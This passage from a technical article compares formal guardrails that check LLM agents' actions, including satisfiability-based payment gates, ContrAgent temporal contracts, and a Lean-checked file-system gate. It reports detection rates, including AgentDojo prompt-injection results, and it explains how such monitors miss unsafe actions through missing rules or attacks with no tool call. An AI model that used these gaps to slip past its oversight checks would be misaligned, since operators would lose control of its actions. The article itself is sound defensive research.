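In the consistency test, the solver can give an unknown fact whichever value makes the action acceptable. "Satisfiable" then means the action is safe in some possible situation, which may not be the real one. If the facts and the action together fix every value used in the rules, only one situation is possible and the two tests agree.

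New information can turn an "allow" from the consistency test into a "block", but by monotonicity it can't overturn an "allow" from the entailment test. As with any premises, the gate must first confirm that K and A are satisfiable together. The entailment test blocks safe actions when information is missing, which could stop a lot of work while the role service is down.

### A guardrail based on satisfiability

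*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the consistency test. The system translates a proposed action into a formula, combines it with the current state and the safety rules, and executes the action if the solver z3 returns "satisfiable".

Their safety proof is by induction. The starting state obeys the rules, and a blocked action leaves the state unchanged. If the solver returns "satisfiable", they conclude that the new state obeys the rules too, because the formula contained them. That conclusion doesn't follow in general, as Ben's case shows. In a second proof, in an appendix, they also infer "the rules are true" from "the rules can be true". Both proofs are valid only if the state and the action determine everything the rules depend on.

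In the paper's payment example, this is true of transfers. The state consists of the total paid out today (o), the daily limit (ℓ) and the agent's privilege level (p), which start at 0, 500 and 1. There are two rules:

- o ≤ ℓ
- if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10

A transfer of x changes the total from o to o + x and leaves the limit unchanged. After a transfer of 350, another of 250 would bring the total to 600. The total and the limit both have fixed values, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the system correctly blocks the transfer.

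The printed definition of a change to the limit gives the new limit and the new total but not the new privilege level. If the new limit is 600, the solver can satisfy the second rule by setting the new level to 10, although the agent's real level is still 1. With the formulas as printed, the consistency test would therefore allow a change that the rule should forbid, while the entailment test would block it. Wu and colleagues get the intended result in their worked proof by comparing the new limit with the old privilege level, but the printed rule compares values from the same moment. Stating in the definition that the privilege level stays the same would fix this.

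The software probably includes such a constraint, because it blocked every forbidden change in tests covering 60 attempts to exceed or alter limits and 30 legitimate payments. The system decided every case correctly for five models, while a sixth produced no valid actions. Wu and colleagues wrote the cases for this system and describe them as illustrations, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other tasks. Switching to the entailment test would repair the induction without anyone having to confirm that every value is fixed.

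### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules concern the order of actions, such as "check the certificate before lifting the block". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which enforces such rules on an agent's tool calls. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's actions. The contracts use the temporal operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next action") and U ("until").

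One of their formulas requires a policy check before any refund. For the payroll agent, it becomes:

(¬lift U check) ∨ G ¬lift

This formula means that either the agent lifts no block until it has checked the certificate, or it never lifts a block. U requires the check to happen at some point, so the second half is needed to allow sessions with no check and no lifted block. The predicate "check" should mean that the checker approved the certificate, not just that the agent called the checker.

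During a run, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- FAIL: the agent has broken the guarantee, and no later action can repair it.
- IDLE: the assumption can no longer be true, so the contract requires nothing of the agent.
- ACTIVE: neither of these is certain yet.

The payroll contract has no special assumption and starts as ACTIVE. Lifting the block before checking the certificate would change the verdict to FAIL, so if the agent proposes this, ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs and can tell the agent which check is missing. If the agent then checks the certificate and lifts the block, the contract stays ACTIVE. An ACTIVE verdict therefore doesn't show that the agent has done everything required.

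Some contracts can fail only when the session ends. G(lift → F log) means "whenever the agent lifts a block, it eventually writes a log entry". The entry could always come later, so the verdict stays ACTIVE until the end of the session, after the block has already been lifted. G(lift → X log) requires the entry to be the next action, so ContrAgent can reject any other action. But if the agent stops after lifting the block, ContrAgent can't force it to write the entry.

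Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which contains customer-service tasks with written procedures. Some tasks are permitted and others are forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
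| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, ContrAgent still stopped 98% of the forbidden tasks, while the prompt stopped only 45%. The share of permitted tasks the agent completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because the choice of model affects the agent's ability to do the work, though not ContrAgent's verdicts.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data. For GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of attack-free tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. A replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a block. The contracts also took their list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a deployed agent would have no such list.

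### How a sound checker misses unsafe actions

Koomullil tested action checks in a small file system, with an agent running GPT-5. The rules covered which folders the agent could use, who owned a file, how old it was and how many files the agent could delete. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the agent's runs, and the Lean-checked gate blocked 12 of them (67%, 95% interval 44% to 89%). A deny-list, which blocks actions matching forbidden text patterns, stopped five (28%), and none were stopped when the agent had no checks.

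The gate blocked none of six legitimate actions that changed or deleted files. With so few cases, the true rate of false blocks could be as high as 39%. The gate did block one harmless request to inspect a path outside the permitted folder, but that request is not included in the count of false blocks.

The gate stopped every action that violated a written condition, as its theorem guarantees, but it fell far short of Koomullil's target of stopping 95% of unsafe actions. It missed six. Five were deletions, which the conditions allowed because they stayed within the permitted number. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the conditions for moving files set no limit on how recently a file had changed.

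It is debatable whether the five deletions should count as failures, because the rules allowed them even though the test labeled them unsafe. Koomullil kept the failed target as the official result and recorded the mismatch as a flaw in the test's design. A lower deletion limit or an extra condition would have changed the result, but a better proof would not have.

ContrAgent shows the same pattern on a larger scale. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs from various models, the contracts detected 75.1%. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the undetected quarter to missing rules, not misread events. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts detected only 54.7% of 95 unsafe recorded runs, a much lower share than the live result would suggest.

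### What the checks cost

The checks themselves can take less than a millisecond. Wu and colleagues' solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with about 15 seconds for a language model acting as judge. This excludes the time the agent needs to write the action. ContrAgent typically took 0.16 milliseconds per call on AgentDojo. But comparable figures are rare. In their survey of safe agents, Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found overhead reported in milliseconds for only one. None of the 38 studies they surveyed measured the effect on the time to complete a whole task.

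The loss of usefulness from checking actions could matter more than the delay. The survey highlights the "verifier tax", a finding from Sah and colleagues. Their verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues list this as evidence that enforcement reduces the share of tasks agents complete successfully and safely.

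The original figures don't support that reading. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed 0.0% of tasks safely without a verifier and 0.6% with a policy-aware one. The share completed with a violation barely changed, from 21.2% to 20.9%. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, safe success rose from 0.7% to 4.7%. Both models' safe success was close to zero without a verifier. The verifier was also the same small language model in another role, so the study provides little evidence about formal checks. Agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. After an action was blocked, the agent failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of cases.

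Much of the difference between systems seems to come from what happens after a block. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is writing. With GPT-5, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the usefulness score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard predicts violations and warns of them. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while agents still completed 80.4% of tasks. None of the studies compared ProbGuard with strict blocking on the same tasks. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of the field's nine main claims, including those about the verifier tax and perfect enforcement.

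### How far narrow rules go

Narrow rules are useful because some of the most serious harms are easy to specify, such as a payment above a limit or a change to who can read a database. A gate applies such a rule the same way whichever model runs the agent, and the agent cannot change the verdict by arguing. The gate can also record why it blocked an action. In Koomullil's pilot, every block recorded the failed condition and the value that caused the failure. Wu and colleagues consider their method better suited to a short list of non-negotiable limits than to broad business rules.

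They also acknowledge that their verifier proves only that an action breaks none of the written rules, not that it is safe. Many harms involve no forbidden action. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some affected only the text of the agent's answer, so a gate on tool calls had nothing to block.

Adding more rules can make the results harder to interpret. On τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 never completed a task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Almost all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Few people would call that rule a safeguard against serious harm. Without the rule, Claude 3.7 completed between 19% and 59% of tasks in all four attempts with no violation, depending on the type of task.

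Narrow rules therefore work best when an agent can do only a few kinds of things and the harm depends on facts the gate can read. The payroll agent's permission changes fit this description. The company can write a precondition for each kind of change, require the entailment test and send everything else to an administrator. The administrator then spends a few minutes on an unlisted kind of action that would otherwise go through unchecked. A missing condition on a listed action remains dangerous, so someone who knows what else is on the payroll server should review the precondition for lifting the block.
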